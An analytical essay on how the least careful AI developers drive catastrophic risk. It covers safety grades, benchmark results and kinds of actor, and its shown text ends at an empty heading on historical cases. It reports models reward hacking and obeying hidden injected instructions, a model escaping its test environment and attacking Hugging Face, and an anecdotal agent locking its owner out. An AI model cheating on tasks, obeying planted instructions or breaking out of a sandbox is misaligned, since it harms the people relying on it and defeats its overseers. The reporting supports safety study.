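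AI developers also face such decisions repeatedly. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that catastrophic misuse, for example, could happen at many stages of development, including long after AI reaches human level. If a step is worth −2, at least one of five developers would wrongly take it 10.9% of the time. Over ten such steps, the chance of at least one mistake is 68%, if errors at each step are independent of those at earlier steps. Developers can learn from repetition, but only if the early mistakes are visible and survivable.

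The assumption that everyone wants the same thing is the hardest to defend. Rendall and colleagues apply the curse to AI and expect even responsible developers to disagree about what is safe. They also quote Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Aleksandr Wang, who warn that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI rather than fall behind a rival. Such an official may understand the facts as well as anyone else and only be willing to take a greater risk.

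Better judgement doesn't help in such a case. Suppose a step is worth −1 by everyone else's values but +1 by the official's. With errors as before, he proceeds 84.1% of the time. Halving his errors raises this to 97.7%, because he sees more clearly that the step serves his aims. Sharing evidence with him, or with a hostile actor, could have the same effect. Only a rule that he accepts or that others can enforce would stop him.

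Disagreement about values can also increase the number of actors who decide alone. *Servant of Many Masters* (2017) describes two nations that cannot agree on what a jointly owned AI system should do, so each builds its own, under time pressure. Even without time pressure, going from one decision-maker to two would raise the chance that someone wrongly takes the step worth −1 from 15.9% to 29.2%. The paper proposes designing AI systems that are easier to own jointly, so that nations have less reason to build separate ones.

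## How much safety practice differs between developers

The argument that the least careful developer sets the overall risk assumes that developers differ in care. Some organisations check this by grading what developers do and publish, and others by testing how finished models behave. Both approaches find large differences but rank developers differently, and neither kind of score estimates how likely a developer is to cause a catastrophe.

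### Grades for what developers do

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) provides the broadest set of grades. The Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, published this fourth edition in July. Its staff collected evidence up to 3 June on 37 indicators for nine companies, including whether a company tests its models for dangerous capabilities, whether outsiders can test them before release, and whether employees can safely report problems.

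Seven reviewers then gave the companies letter grades in six domains. The reviewers included Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard textbook on AI, and Yi Zeng, who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing. Not every reviewer graded every domain, and each decided how much weight to give each indicator. An A is worth 4.0, a C 2.0 and an F 0. The Institute averaged the reviewers' grades within each domain, then averaged the domain scores.

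| Developer | Score | Overall grade, December 2025 → July 2026 | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ → C+ | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ → C | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C → C | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
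| Meta | 1.32 | D → D+ | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D → D- | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- → D- | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | 0.65 | D → F | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | D → F | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | 0.33 | new → F | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

The Institute appears to round scores down to the nearest letter grade, so small differences can look large. OpenAI received a C because its score of 2.28 is just below the 2.3 needed for a C+, though one passage of the index still lists it as a C+. xAI missed a passing grade by 0.05 points. The 0.01 difference between Z.ai and Alibaba is too small to mean anything. The 0.69 drop from Google DeepMind to Meta is the largest between neighbours in the ranking and is harder to attribute to chance, but the Institute keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential, so outsiders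 can't tell how much the reviewers disagreed.

Meta rose from sixth place to fourth between the two editions, and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. Changes in the method may explain some of this movement. The Institute added two indicators to the domain on current harms, one on safety incidents and one on military use, and a new reviewer joined the panel.

The ranking also varies by domain. Z.ai and Alibaba did better than Meta on current harms, where one reviewer cited a $375 million jury finding against Meta over children's safety. xAI failed that domain after reports that its Grok model had generated child sexual abuse material on a large scale. But xAI did better than Z.ai and Alibaba on risk assessment. A reviewer found "gaping holes" in xAI's testing, but the panel found little of substance to assess at the two Chinese companies.

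The highest-ranked companies also got low grades, so gaps would remain even if the others copied them. In existential safety, which covers plans for controlling systems that match or exceed human abilities, the best grade was a D+. None of the nine companies had tested the models under review in human uplift trials, which measure how much an AI system helps people to do something harmful. Almost none had secured a truly independent review of its safety tests. The reviewers criticised all four of the highest-ranked companies for weakening their pause pledges. OpenAI disclosed that its own staff had already used the model widely for some time before outsiders finished testing it.

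A different panel might have been more generous. One reviewer, Sneha Revanur, leads a group that campaigns for AI regulation, and another, David Krueger, initiated a well-known public statement on AI risk. The Institute says it chose people without conflicts of interest, but acknowledges that their backgrounds shape their judgements. The choice of panel probably affects the grades themselves more than the developers' ranking, because strict reviewers usually grade every developer strictly.

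### How the models behave

A developer can have excellent policies and still release a model that behaves badly. Gray Swan, which sells security testing for AI, compares models directly in its Frontier Hazard Tracker. By December 2026 the tracker had 17 criteria, 12 of which Gray Swan had just added with the chip maker Nvidia. *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*, an article on the Bulgarian news site Fakti.bg, gives results for two kinds of test.

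One is for cheating, also called reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing the task it was given. The other is for hidden instructions, which an attacker plants in material that the model reads while working. The attack succeeds if the model obeys them.

The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, has its own cheating test, CheatBench. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports the test's results. On all three tests, a lower percentage is better.

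| Test | Lowest rates | Highest rates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cheating (Gray Swan) | OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 0.8%; Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 4.1% | Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, 62.8%; xAI's Grok 4.7, 50.9% |
| Hidden instructions (Gray Swan) | Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 2.3%, and Gemini 4 Carbon, 2.5% | Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, 94.3%; Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, 64.7% |
| Cheating (CheatBench) | Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11%; Meta's Muse Spark 1.3, 39% | xAI's Grok, 78%; Google's Gemini and DeepSeek's model, 75% each |

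Google has both the best result on hidden instructions and the worst on Gray Swan's cheating test, but for different models. Flash is an older and lighter product than Argon, so Google may take more care with its flagship, or resisting attackers and doing a task honestly may be separate problems. Either way, a single score for Google's carefulness would hide the difference between these results.

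Claude did well on both cheating tests, while Grok and at least some Gemini models did badly. OpenAI's results may differ between the two. GPT-6.2 Astra came first on Gray Swan's test, but Meta's Muse Spark came second on CheatBench with a cheating rate of 39%, so any OpenAI model in that test must have cheated more often than that. Meta's second place is also better than its D+ from the Future of Life Institute would suggest.

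Small differences in these tests deserve little weight. Gray Swan's cheating test used 25 scenarios, so the gap between 0.8% and 4.1% might disappear with another 25, though the gap between 4.1% and 50.9% is much less likely to disappear. Mantas Mazeika, who worked on CheatBench, told IT Brew that an instruction such as "Do your own work" can sometimes limit cheating. A model's score therefore depends partly on how the tester words the task.

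The choice of tasks can matter even more. According to MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), the testing organisation METR found that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts on an early version of a programming test. Anthropic's later Opus 5.5 had the lowest rate on CheatBench. Anthropic may have fixed much of the problem between the two models, or the programming test may have prompted more cheating than CheatBench does, and these figures aren't enough to tell which.

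How models rank on resistance to attacks can also depend on the test. Cisco, which sells security products, tested 15 models with single-message attacks and with longer conversations. SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks* reports that the models did not rank in the same order on both. A buyer who looked only at single-message results could pick a model that fails after a few more attempts.

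Earlier models from the same company also differed in safety. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models. The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests* reports that Anthropic found OpenAI's o3 better aligned with safety goals than Anthropic's own models, but found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 would help plan terrorist attacks and design bioweapons. OpenAI found Claude more prone than its own models to certain jailbreaks. Which company appeared more careful therefore depended on which OpenAI model was examined.

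A model with a low rate of successful attacks can still be hijacked, especially by people who keep trying. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) describes a Gray Swan competition in which 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 leading models with hidden instructions, and every model was hijacked at least once.

### Testing whether models refuse

On 1 December 2026 Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, launched its own Safety Index, covering 56 models. According to the firm's *Toward a safer future* (2026), the index combines five sets of tests, on subjects such as cyberattacks and weapons. The tests pair harmful requests with harmless ones of the same type. A model that refused every request would be safe but useless, so the score combines the share of harmful requests a model refuses with the share of harmless ones it answers,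 and gives more weight to the refusals.

Artificial Analysis tested closed models through their developers' services, where separate filters may catch what the model lets through, but ran open-weight models on its own machines without such filters. The comparison fairly reflects what a determined attacker would face, because someone who has downloaded a model can leave the filter out. It measures developers' care less fairly, because a developer gets no credit for publishing a good filter alongside its open-weight model.

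*Toward a safer future* opens with recent incidents in which models caused harm while persistently pursuing a goal. The index doesn't test for this, because it only measures what models refuse. A model could refuse every request for a bomb recipe and still break into another company's computers to finish a task. Artificial Analysis calls the index a starting point and plans to add tests for harmful tool use. Artificial Analysis also left out manipulation and bias, where people disagree about the right response.

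Refusals matter most for the weakest-link version of the argument, in which attackers look for the least guarded model. FAR.AI reports in *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) that the cost of breaking the safeguards of four leading models differed more than a hundredfold.

It is less clear whether open-weight models as a group are less safe. In *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, Whitehead (2026) reported that open-weight models did worst in Gray Swan's tracker. But *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring* found that open-weight and closed models were about equally safe across a broad range, except on biological risks.

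### The testers' commercial ties

Gray Swan works for many of the developers its tracker ranks, although journalists called the tracker independent. In a press release, Gray Swan (2026) named Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta as users of its services. Forbes' *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini* adds Google DeepMind, xAI and ByteDance. It also mentions that Gray Swan's co-founder Zico Kolter sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI.

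OpenAI, whose model came first in the cheating test, is a client of Gray Swan, but there is no sign that Gray Swan favoured it. Google and xAI are also clients, and their models had the two worst results in that test. Nvidia helped to write the new tests, and its model did worst against hidden instructions.

Some developers may do well in testing partly because their models have already met similar attacks. In *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship*, Gray Swan offers developers private attacks on their models before release, and training that makes safeguards harder to remove. A developer that buys these services would have a model that is safer against those attacks, but perhaps not against ones Gray Swan hadn't thought of. Gray Swan also sells software that blocks harmful inputs and outputs, so it has a financial interest in finding that models are vulnerable.

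Artificial Analysis's index isn't a fully independent check on these results. The company launched it alongside a list of risks that it developed with Nvidia and Microsoft, and Gray Swan was among the supporters.

### What the scores leave out

The Future of Life Institute relied mainly on public information. It acknowledges that this makes it hard to tell a company that does little from one that discloses little, and that it couldn't verify companies' claims. Information sharing is also one of the graded domains and makes up a sixth of the overall score. Judging by the published grades, leaving that domain out might swap Z.ai and Alibaba but wouldn't otherwise change the ranking. But disclosure also affects the other domains, because reviewers can't give credit for tests they don't know about.

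Some indicators measure a company's opinions more than how careful it is. One is whether the company has endorsed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe. A developer could test its models thoroughly and still disagree with the call.

The Institute also sent the companies a questionnaire. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai replied, and Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not. Replying counts as an indicator and can also help a company on other indicators. For example, Google DeepMind and Meta used the questionnaire to share details about how their staff can report concerns. A company that had similar arrangements but neither published them nor replied would appear to have none.

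Mistral, which ranked last, gave the reviewers no defence of its practices. Its silence can't fully explain its grade, because it also did much worse than most of the others on public safety benchmarks, which anyone can run without its help. The reviewers thought its leaders consistently played down the risks of advanced AI. If they are right, the problem may be poor judgement as well as low effort.

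American companies tend to publish voluntary commitments, while Chinese law requires companies to register algorithms, assess security before launch and label AI-generated content, with fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5% of turnover. A Chinese developer may therefore take precautions that it never describes in a safety framework. The Institute gave its reviewers a summary of the Chinese rules so that they could allow for such precautions.

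Compliance with Chinese regulation is weak evidence that a developer takes care to prevent catastrophes, because, according to the Institute, no binding Chinese national rule or standard explicitly covers the extreme risks of frontier AI. The Institute attributes Z.ai's and Alibaba's grades largely to Chinese regulation, which suggests that the rules raised them. Law alone doesn't guarantee good practice by developers in Europe, such as Mistral, either.

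Even a perfectly accurate grade leaves out capability and the number of deployments, so it can't give the probability of catastrophe. Anthropic's score is eight times Mistral's, but nobody knows how much each grade point lowers the chance that a deployment goes seriously wrong, so Anthropic isn't necessarily eight times as safe.

Two invented conversions from grades to risk give very different gaps between companies. Suppose all nine companies had equally capable models and made the same number of deployments. If each extra grade point halved a small risk, Mistral would be about five times as dangerous as Anthropic and would account for 19% of the total risk. If each point cut the risk to a tenth, Mistral would be more than 200 times as dangerous, but it would account for only 34% of the total because DeepSeek and xAI are close behind it.

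The five companies that score below 1.0 would together account for 76% of the risk under the milder assumption and 95% under the stronger one. So even if differences in care had a very large effect on risk, judging by these grades, most of it would come from a group of careless developers rather than from a single worst one.

These figures cover only developers that somebody chose to grade. The Institute selected companies by the performance of their models, their continued investment and their region. It didn't grade Nvidia or Moonshot, whose models did worst at resisting hidden instructions. There are also no grades for state laboratories that publish nothing, small companies that strip the safeguards from downloaded models, or thieves. The Institute couldn't assess how well the nine companies protect their models from theft, because they rarely disclose it, so the grades give little idea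 of how easily someone could steal one.

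## Who the least careful developers are likely to be

The actors who might be least careful range from large companies and armies to thieves and people working at home. They differ in how much they can build themselves, and those who can't build a system depend on what others sell, publish or fail to guard.

### Well-funded firms behind the leaders

xAI, Meta, Mistral and the large Chinese developers train their own models. The Chinese firms' main shortage is chips. Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls* reports that DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in remarks leaked in July 2026 that he needed 200,000 Huawei chips to train a frontier model, and that Huawei could give him only 16,000. He expected the shortage to last at least three years.

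Some firms may be getting around this shortage. Michael Kratsios, a White House official, says Moonshot almost certainly trained its Kimi K3 model on Nvidia chips smuggled into China or accessed remotely in Thailand. In an earlier case, prosecutors accused two people of illegally exporting tens of millions of dollars' worth of AI chips to China (U.S. Department of Justice, *Two Chinese Nationals Arrested on Federal Complaint*). American developers have also warned the authorities about distillation, in which a rival trains its model on their models' outputs (Martindale, 2026, *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*). It is unclear how much of Kimi K3's ability came from distillation and how much from Moonshot's own engineers.

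These firms want revenue and a place at the frontier. A disaster would hurt them, and courts, customers and investors can punish them for smaller failures, so their likely faults are low effort and poor judgement. Transformer describes Chinese companies' safety practices as much worse than those of American companies. It also warns that the Chinese companies' tendency to publish model parameters could spread dangerous capabilities to people outside any government or company.

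xAI is an American example. SpaceX bought it in February 2026, and more than 50 researchers and engineers had left by May, according to Infobae's *SpaceX despidió a unas 60 personas del equipo que crea videos* (2026). IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Reportedly Renamed SpaceX AI Engineers' Group Chat* (2026) relays a New York Times report that Musk renamed the chat "Sell compute because we can't compete". SpaceX rents computing capacity to Anthropic and Google, and Musk reportedly cared more about revenue per chip than about benchmark scores.

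A company that has fallen behind but still owns huge data centres could become less dangerous, by leaving the frontier to others, or more dangerous, by skipping tests to catch up. A lawsuit described by Сизов (2026) in *xAI звільнила інженера, що підняв тривогу щодо безпеки Grok* gives some support to the second possibility. A former engineer claims that xAI fired him for raising safety concerns. He says he complained repeatedly that the company wasn't prioritising safety, and worried that Grok could help spread information about weapons of mass destruction. These are allegations, but they fit xAI's failing grade from the Future of Life Institute.

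### State and military programmes

The US military gets its frontier models from private firms, although a rich state could train its own. The Center for AI Safety's *Moltbook Exposes Risky AI Behavior* describes a Pentagon directive from the start of 2026 that requires officials to deploy the best new frontier models across the department within 30 days of release. A "Barrier Removal Board" meets monthly to waive technical and regulatory constraints that stand in the way. One project is to build AI agents for managing battles and carrying out strikes.

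The directive states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The officials have considered the risk and chosen to take it, whether or not they judged it well, so this isn't low effort in the ordinary sense. The Center for AI Safety infers that 30 days leaves little time for testing. That seems right for tests of military uses, though a model's developer may have done other tests before release. Here the developer could also be careless, since the Secretary of War announced that xAI's Grok would be deployed throughout the Pentagon.

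Congress can still bind the military, because the board can waive only constraints that aren't written into statute. Suppliers can also refuse, though a government that trained its own model would have no supplier to object. Anthropic reportedly resisted letting the Pentagon use its models for autonomous targeting or surveillance.

States sometimes intend mass harm, or at least prepare for it. At least 15 countries ran biological weapons programmes in the twentieth century, according to the Center for AI Safety, and some states still do. A government with such a programme could use AI to improve its weapons, and its safety rules might not prevent this.

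### What secrecy does to care

A classified programme can vet its staff, restrict what each of them knows and punish carelessness severely, but it can also hide its mistakes from everyone who might have caught them. Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) tells two stories from nuclear history that support different conclusions.

In 1942, scientists in the American atomic bomb programme feared that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Robert Oppenheimer, who later headed the Los Alamos laboratory, told his superior and ordered further calculations. These indicated that it wouldn't happen, and the first nuclear test confirmed this in 1945. Although the programme was secret, its scientists took an unlikely danger seriously and checked it before going ahead.

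In 1954 the United States held Castle Bravo, a secret test of a new hydrogen bomb design. The scientists predicted a yield of 6 megatons, with a range of 4 to 8. They had assumed that only one of the two forms of lithium in the bomb would contribute to the explosion. Both did, and the yield was 15 megatons. Fallout poisoned people on islands downwind and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. Secrecy denied outside physicists the chance to correct the mistake about lithium, though they might have made it too.

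Even developers who calculate a risk carefully may decide to take it. Bostrom imagines that the wartime scientists had found a 1% chance of igniting the atmosphere and needed ten more years to settle the question. He thinks the project's leaders might still have tested the bomb because they feared Germany would get one first.

An accident in July 2026 shows how outsiders can help. The Indian Express' *OpenAI says GPT-5.6 Sol escaped test environment, breached Hugging Face during evaluation* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion, then investigated it with OpenAI. If a military model did the same, its owners might have strong reasons not to tell the victim. But a programme that kept its models on an isolated network would be less likely to have this accident.

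### Insiders and thieves

Thieves can get a frontier model without being able to build one or paying for the research and training, but they don't get the staff who kept it safe. They may want money, an advantage for a foreign government, or simply to try the model out.

In April 2026, Anthropic released its Mythos model only to a small group of companies because it feared hackers would exploit the model's skill at finding software flaws. Liberal.gr's *Anthropic* relays a Bloomberg report that a group of enthusiasts in a private online channel had been using Mythos since the day it was announced. One of them reportedly worked for an Anthropic contractor. Bloomberg's source said the group wanted to experiment, not to do harm. Anthropic confirmed in CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model* that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through an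 outside supplier, and said it had found no sign that its own systems were affected.

The enthusiasts reportedly gained access to Mythos but not a copy of its parameters, so Anthropic can cut them off in a way it couldn't if they had stolen a copy. Even so, the case suggests that a restricted release is less restrictive than it sounds. If curious people could get in, someone with worse intentions might too.

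In October 2026 the FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer whom prosecutors accuse of planting a hidden recording device in the company's offices. OpenAI said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed model parameters, source code or customer data (Khaleej Times, *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of planting bug in office*, 2026). He faces up to five years in prison and a $250,000 fine (Information Age, *OpenAI worker arrested after recording device found in office*). Such penalties may deter an employee who hopes to sell a secret and keep his career, but they are small compared with what a frontier model is worth to a government.

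An older case suggests a more commercial motive. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing In California Arrested For Theft* announced charges against a Google engineer who allegedly took AI trade secrets while secretly working for two Chinese technology companies. None of these cases is known to involve the theft of a complete frontier model. But a skillful theft would go unreported, so the public cases probably understate the problem.

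### People who modify open-weight models

People who modify open-weight models can change how the models behave but can't train comparable ones from scratch. They have to wait for a developer to publish a suitable model, so their models are usually weaker than the best closed ones. Modifying a model costs little, and few people can stop them.

*Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) identified 11,598 models without their original safeguards on Hugging Face. The number of new ones rose from 42 in April 2023 to 872 in March 2025. They averaged 15,461 downloads each, or about 179 million in total, though the ten most popular accounted for at least 14% of these. One user or automated system can download the same model many times, so these figures don't measure the number of users. Hugging Face had flagged only 16.5% of the models as violating its content policy.

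10a Labs, in *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), found 3,471 such models on the same site. It counted only originals, so this doesn't mean that the number has fallen. Chinese models were the basis for 38% of the repositories. It also found 1,643 applications that used these models and classified 25% of them, about 410, as explicitly malicious. The wider market 10a Labs describes includes malware generators, security tools and pornographic services.

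Many users have good reasons to want fewer restrictions. When Hugging Face investigated the attack by OpenAI's models, it used GLM, a Chinese open-weight model, because the safeguards on commercial models usually block the questions such an investigation requires. So the people who modify models aren't all malicious. Their typical fault is closer to low effort, in that they publish a model for anyone to use and take no responsibility for what happens next.

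### Hobbyists, criminals and ideologues

Hobbyists can build useful software around a model someone else trained. OpenClaw, an open-source agent by the engineer Peter Steinberger, can manage its owner's finances, make purchases and reconfigure itself for new tasks. Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about Moltbook* judged it unsafe to use without serious technical expertise and oversight. Many hobbyists have neither, and when they are at fault, the cause is usually poor judgement.

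Moltbook, a social network for such agents, soon filled with alarming posts. In one story, an agent told by its owner to save the environment began spamming other agents, then locked him out of his accounts when he tried to stop it. The Center for AI Safety warns that pranksters may have produced some of the posts, so the story is poor evidence that any agent did this. Moltbook is better evidence of how quickly large numbers of people will connect an agent to their own accounts.

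Criminals have bad intent but mostly want money. A catastrophe would ruin them along with everyone else, so they have reason to avoid one if they foresee it. The malicious applications that 10a Labs counted mostly threaten harm on a smaller scale than a catastrophe.

An ideologue or nihilist might welcome the catastrophe. In 2023, a month after OpenAI launched GPT-4, a developer used it to run ChaosGPT, an agent whose goal was to destroy humanity. It researched nuclear weapons and posted on social media, but couldn't do real damage. This may have been a stunt, but the same stunt with a more capable model could be dangerous. There are also violent people near the AI industry. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026), prosecutors accuse a man of travelling to San Francisco to kill the head of an AI company and throwing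 a petrol bomb at a residence. If the charges are true, he was willing to kill but had only a crude weapon.

### How high a barrier would have to be

Bostrom calls the people who would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves the "apocalyptic residual". He argues that people differ so much that, for any act, however immoral or self-defeating, some small fraction would choose it. Their motives could be hatred, revenge, extortion, delusion or curiosity. He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to this group and that no punishment would deter them. That would be more than 8,000 people in a world of 8 billion.

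If N people could each cause a catastrophe alone, and each has an independent one-in-a-million chance of wanting to, the chance that at least one of them wants to is 1 − 0.999999^N. This is 63% for a million people, 10% for 100,000, and 1% for 10,000. To keep the chance near 1%, only about 10,000 people in the world, or one in 800,000, can have the means. A barrier that stops 99.9% of humanity would still leave eight million people able to act, including about eight who want to.

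The barrier can be lower if each success does less damage. Bostrom imagines that five semi-skilled people could make a small nuclear bomb in a year. Most cities would probably survive, so this might not threaten civilisation. But if the same team could make a pathogen that kills billions after a single release, he thinks civilisation would probably be destroyed within a few years. A year's work by five people is too low a barrier for the worst technologies. Real nuclear weapons are much harder to make, because they need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Only nine states have them, and no non-state group is believed ever to have had one.

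Bostrom estimates that halving the number of dangerous people would cut the risk by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows whether a new technology would require one attacker or thousands. For example, the number required might lie anywhere in a 10,000-fold range, with each of the four tenfold steps equally likely. Halving the number of dangerous people would then cover only about 0.3 of one step, so it would make a difference in about 7.5% of cases. It is more useful to screen the few people with access while a technology still needs special equipment. For AI, that would mean vetting staff at the leading developers before similar models become widely available.

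The one-in-a-million figure is a guess, and my calculation assumes that skill and malice are unrelated and that everyone who tries succeeds. Bostrom considers it an open question whether any such technology exists. But once somebody publishes or leaks a frontier model, an attacker needs only the computers to run it and whatever else the attack requires, such as laboratory skill.

### Carelessness and capability compared

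The table ranks the five kinds of actor by judgement, not measurement. The carelessness rank is based on how little an actor would probably do to prevent a catastrophe if it had a dangerous system. The capability rank is based on the strongest system the actor could plausibly use for its own purposes. Where a group is mixed, both ranks describe its more dangerous members.

| Actor | Can build | Has to obtain | Likely fault | Carelessness (1 = least careful) | Capability (1 = most capable) |
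| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hobbyists, criminals and ideologues | Software around a model | The model | Poor judgement or bad intent | 1 | 5 |
| People who modify open-weight models | Altered versions | The original model | Low effort, sometimes bad intent | 2 | 4 |
| Insiders and thieves | Little | A finished frontier model | Bad intent or poor judgement | 3 | 2 |
| Well-funded firms behind the leaders | Models near the frontier | Chips, rivals' outputs | Low effort or poor judgement | 4 | 3 |
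| State and military programmes | Their own models, if rich enough | Commercial frontier models | Poor judgement, sometimes bad intent | 5 | 1 |

The ranking by carelessness is almost the reverse of the ranking by capability. States and lagging firms could easily swap places on carelessness, because most of the evidence about states is secret. The thieves' capability rank depends on them stealing a complete model.

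A thief who takes a frontier model would be both highly capable and careless, especially if the thief works for a hostile government with the computers to run it. Among actors operating openly, xAI and Moonshot come closest to that combination. xAI has vast computing power and a failing safety grade. Moonshot's Kimi K3 was good enough to alarm Washington, and a later Kimi model had the second-worst result in Gray Swan's test of hidden instructions. The Pentagon would join them if its board waived the most important tests.

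Such actors may be more dangerous than those at either end of the table, because the chance of a catastrophe depends on carelessness multiplied by capability. But the order could change quickly if a developer published the parameters of a frontier model. Hobbyists, criminals and ideologues, who are already the least careful, would gain most of its capability within days.

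## Scientists and states that defied safety agreements in other fields

AI has had few shared safety agreements, so it is hard to say how often developers would break one. Other fields have a longer record. In five cases, a scientist, a sect, a businessman or a state did something that most others capable of it had agreed not to do. In two more, recombinant DNA research and human cloning, the restraint held.

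### He Jiankui's edited babies, 2018

By 2015 scientists could edit the genes of a human embryo, but a child born from an edited embryo could pass any mistakes on to later generations. That year an international summit declared it irresponsible to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo until scientists had settled the safety questions and society broadly accepted the use, as *Lessons Learned From Failures and Success Stories of HIV Breakthroughs* recounts. Chinese guidelines also prohibited this, according to *The Ethics of Human Embryo Editing via CRISPR-Cas9 Technology*.

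In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls from embryos he had edited. He had tried to disable a gene that HIV uses to enter cells, and said the girls needed protection because their father carried the virus. *Getting serious about the challenge of regulating germline gene therapy* reports that experts immediately rejected this reason, because doctors can already prevent a father from passing on HIV without editing embryos.

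He Jiankui didn't need a large programme. *Girl’s undisclosed death in gene-editing trial raises red flags* (McCarthy, 2026) describes him as a little-known, entrepreneurial scientist at a recently founded institution. The editing tool, CRISPR, was already in wide use, two embryologists helped him, and the parents received treatment, care and allowances worth $40,000. According to *Addressing Conflicts of Interest and Conflicts of Commitment in Public Advocacy*, it remains unclear how much support he had from institutions and from other scientists in contact with him.

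Chinese authorities acted only after the genome-edited twins were born. He Jiankui said the twins were well, but they may carry unintended mutations, and he hadn't properly reported signs of these in the embryos. Braun and Meacham (2019), in *The trust game*, report that 122 Chinese scientists condemned the work as unfair to their many honest colleagues. In December 2019 a court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan for practising medicine illegally. *Legal reflections on the case of genome-edited babies* reports that one colleague received two years and the other 18 months with probation. China then tightened its rules.

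### Martin Cline's gene therapy, 1980

Cline was much more established. He headed a department at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), and wanted to treat inherited blood disorders by adding a working gene to patients' bone marrow cells. American rules required one committee to approve experiments on people and another to approve work with recombinant DNA, which is DNA combined from different sources. *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, which Robert Mullan Cook-Deegan wrote for a US bioethics commission, describes how the two committees at first deferred to each other. Cline was then allowed to reject direct competitors as reviewers, and the four outside experts who reviewed the plan all thought it premature.

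In July 1980, 14 months after he first applied, Cline treated a 21-year-old woman in Israel and a 16-year-old girl in Italy. UCLA rejected his proposal the day after he finished. He had gained access to the patients through foreign hospitals. He won approval in Israel partly by promising not to use recombinant DNA, but he used it anyway and told neither patient.

Rumours spread among blood specialists. Cline denied the experiments when an ethicist from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, telephoned him. A Los Angeles Times reporter broke the story that October. Cline had irradiated the patients' marrow to make room for the altered cells, and neither patient benefited, as ASGCT's *Timeline of Gene and Cell Therapy* confirms. Both lived for more than a decade, helped by a conventional treatment.

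Cline resigned as head of department and lost several grants. According to a National Academies timeline, the NIH barred him from funding, but Cook-Deegan's more detailed account mentions only that for three years he had to attach the investigators' report to new applications. Cline maintained that he had acted for his patients. Cook-Deegan doubts this because the method had never worked in animals under similar conditions and a better treatment was already in trials. He suggests that Cline was attracted by fame and the chance to be first. The scandal led the NIH's recombinant DNA committee to review gene therapy nationally, and it had considered 149 proposals by the end of 1996.

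### Soviet biological weapons after 1972

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 prohibits countries from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons. The Soviet Union joined it but secretly continued its weapons programme. The programme had state money and laboratories, part of it ran under a civilian organisation called Biopreparat, and the convention provided for no inspectors. Kanatjan Alibekov, Biopreparat's former deputy chief, later wrote that he and his colleagues hadn't believed the Americans had given up their own weapons.

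In April 1979, an anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk killed at least 66 people. Officials blamed contaminated meat. The military didn't even tell local health authorities what had happened, and Scientific American's *Time to Worry about Anthrax Again* suggests that doctors might have saved more lives if they had known. British and West German newspapers reported the outbreak. American analysts then rechecked their satellite images and found roadblocks and decontamination trucks around a military compound, according to the National Security Archive.

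Despite these suspicions, the weapons work continued unabated until 1992, according to *Anthrax in USSR* (2011). That year, 13 years after the outbreak, President Boris Yeltsin admitted the military's responsibility, and Russia let in a team of Western scientists. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) showed that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip running downwind from the military facility.

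Alibekov, a former official, told PBS Frontline that workers had forgotten to replace a filter in an exhaust system. He guessed that hundreds of thousands could have died if the wind had blown towards the main part of the city. The missing filter shows that a programme run with bad intent can also be careless about safety. Even after the admission, Russia kept Western inspectors out of the facility, and The National Interest's *The Story of the Deadly Anthrax Outbreak* says the cause is still treated in Russia as an open question.

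### Aum Shinrikyo, 1990–1995

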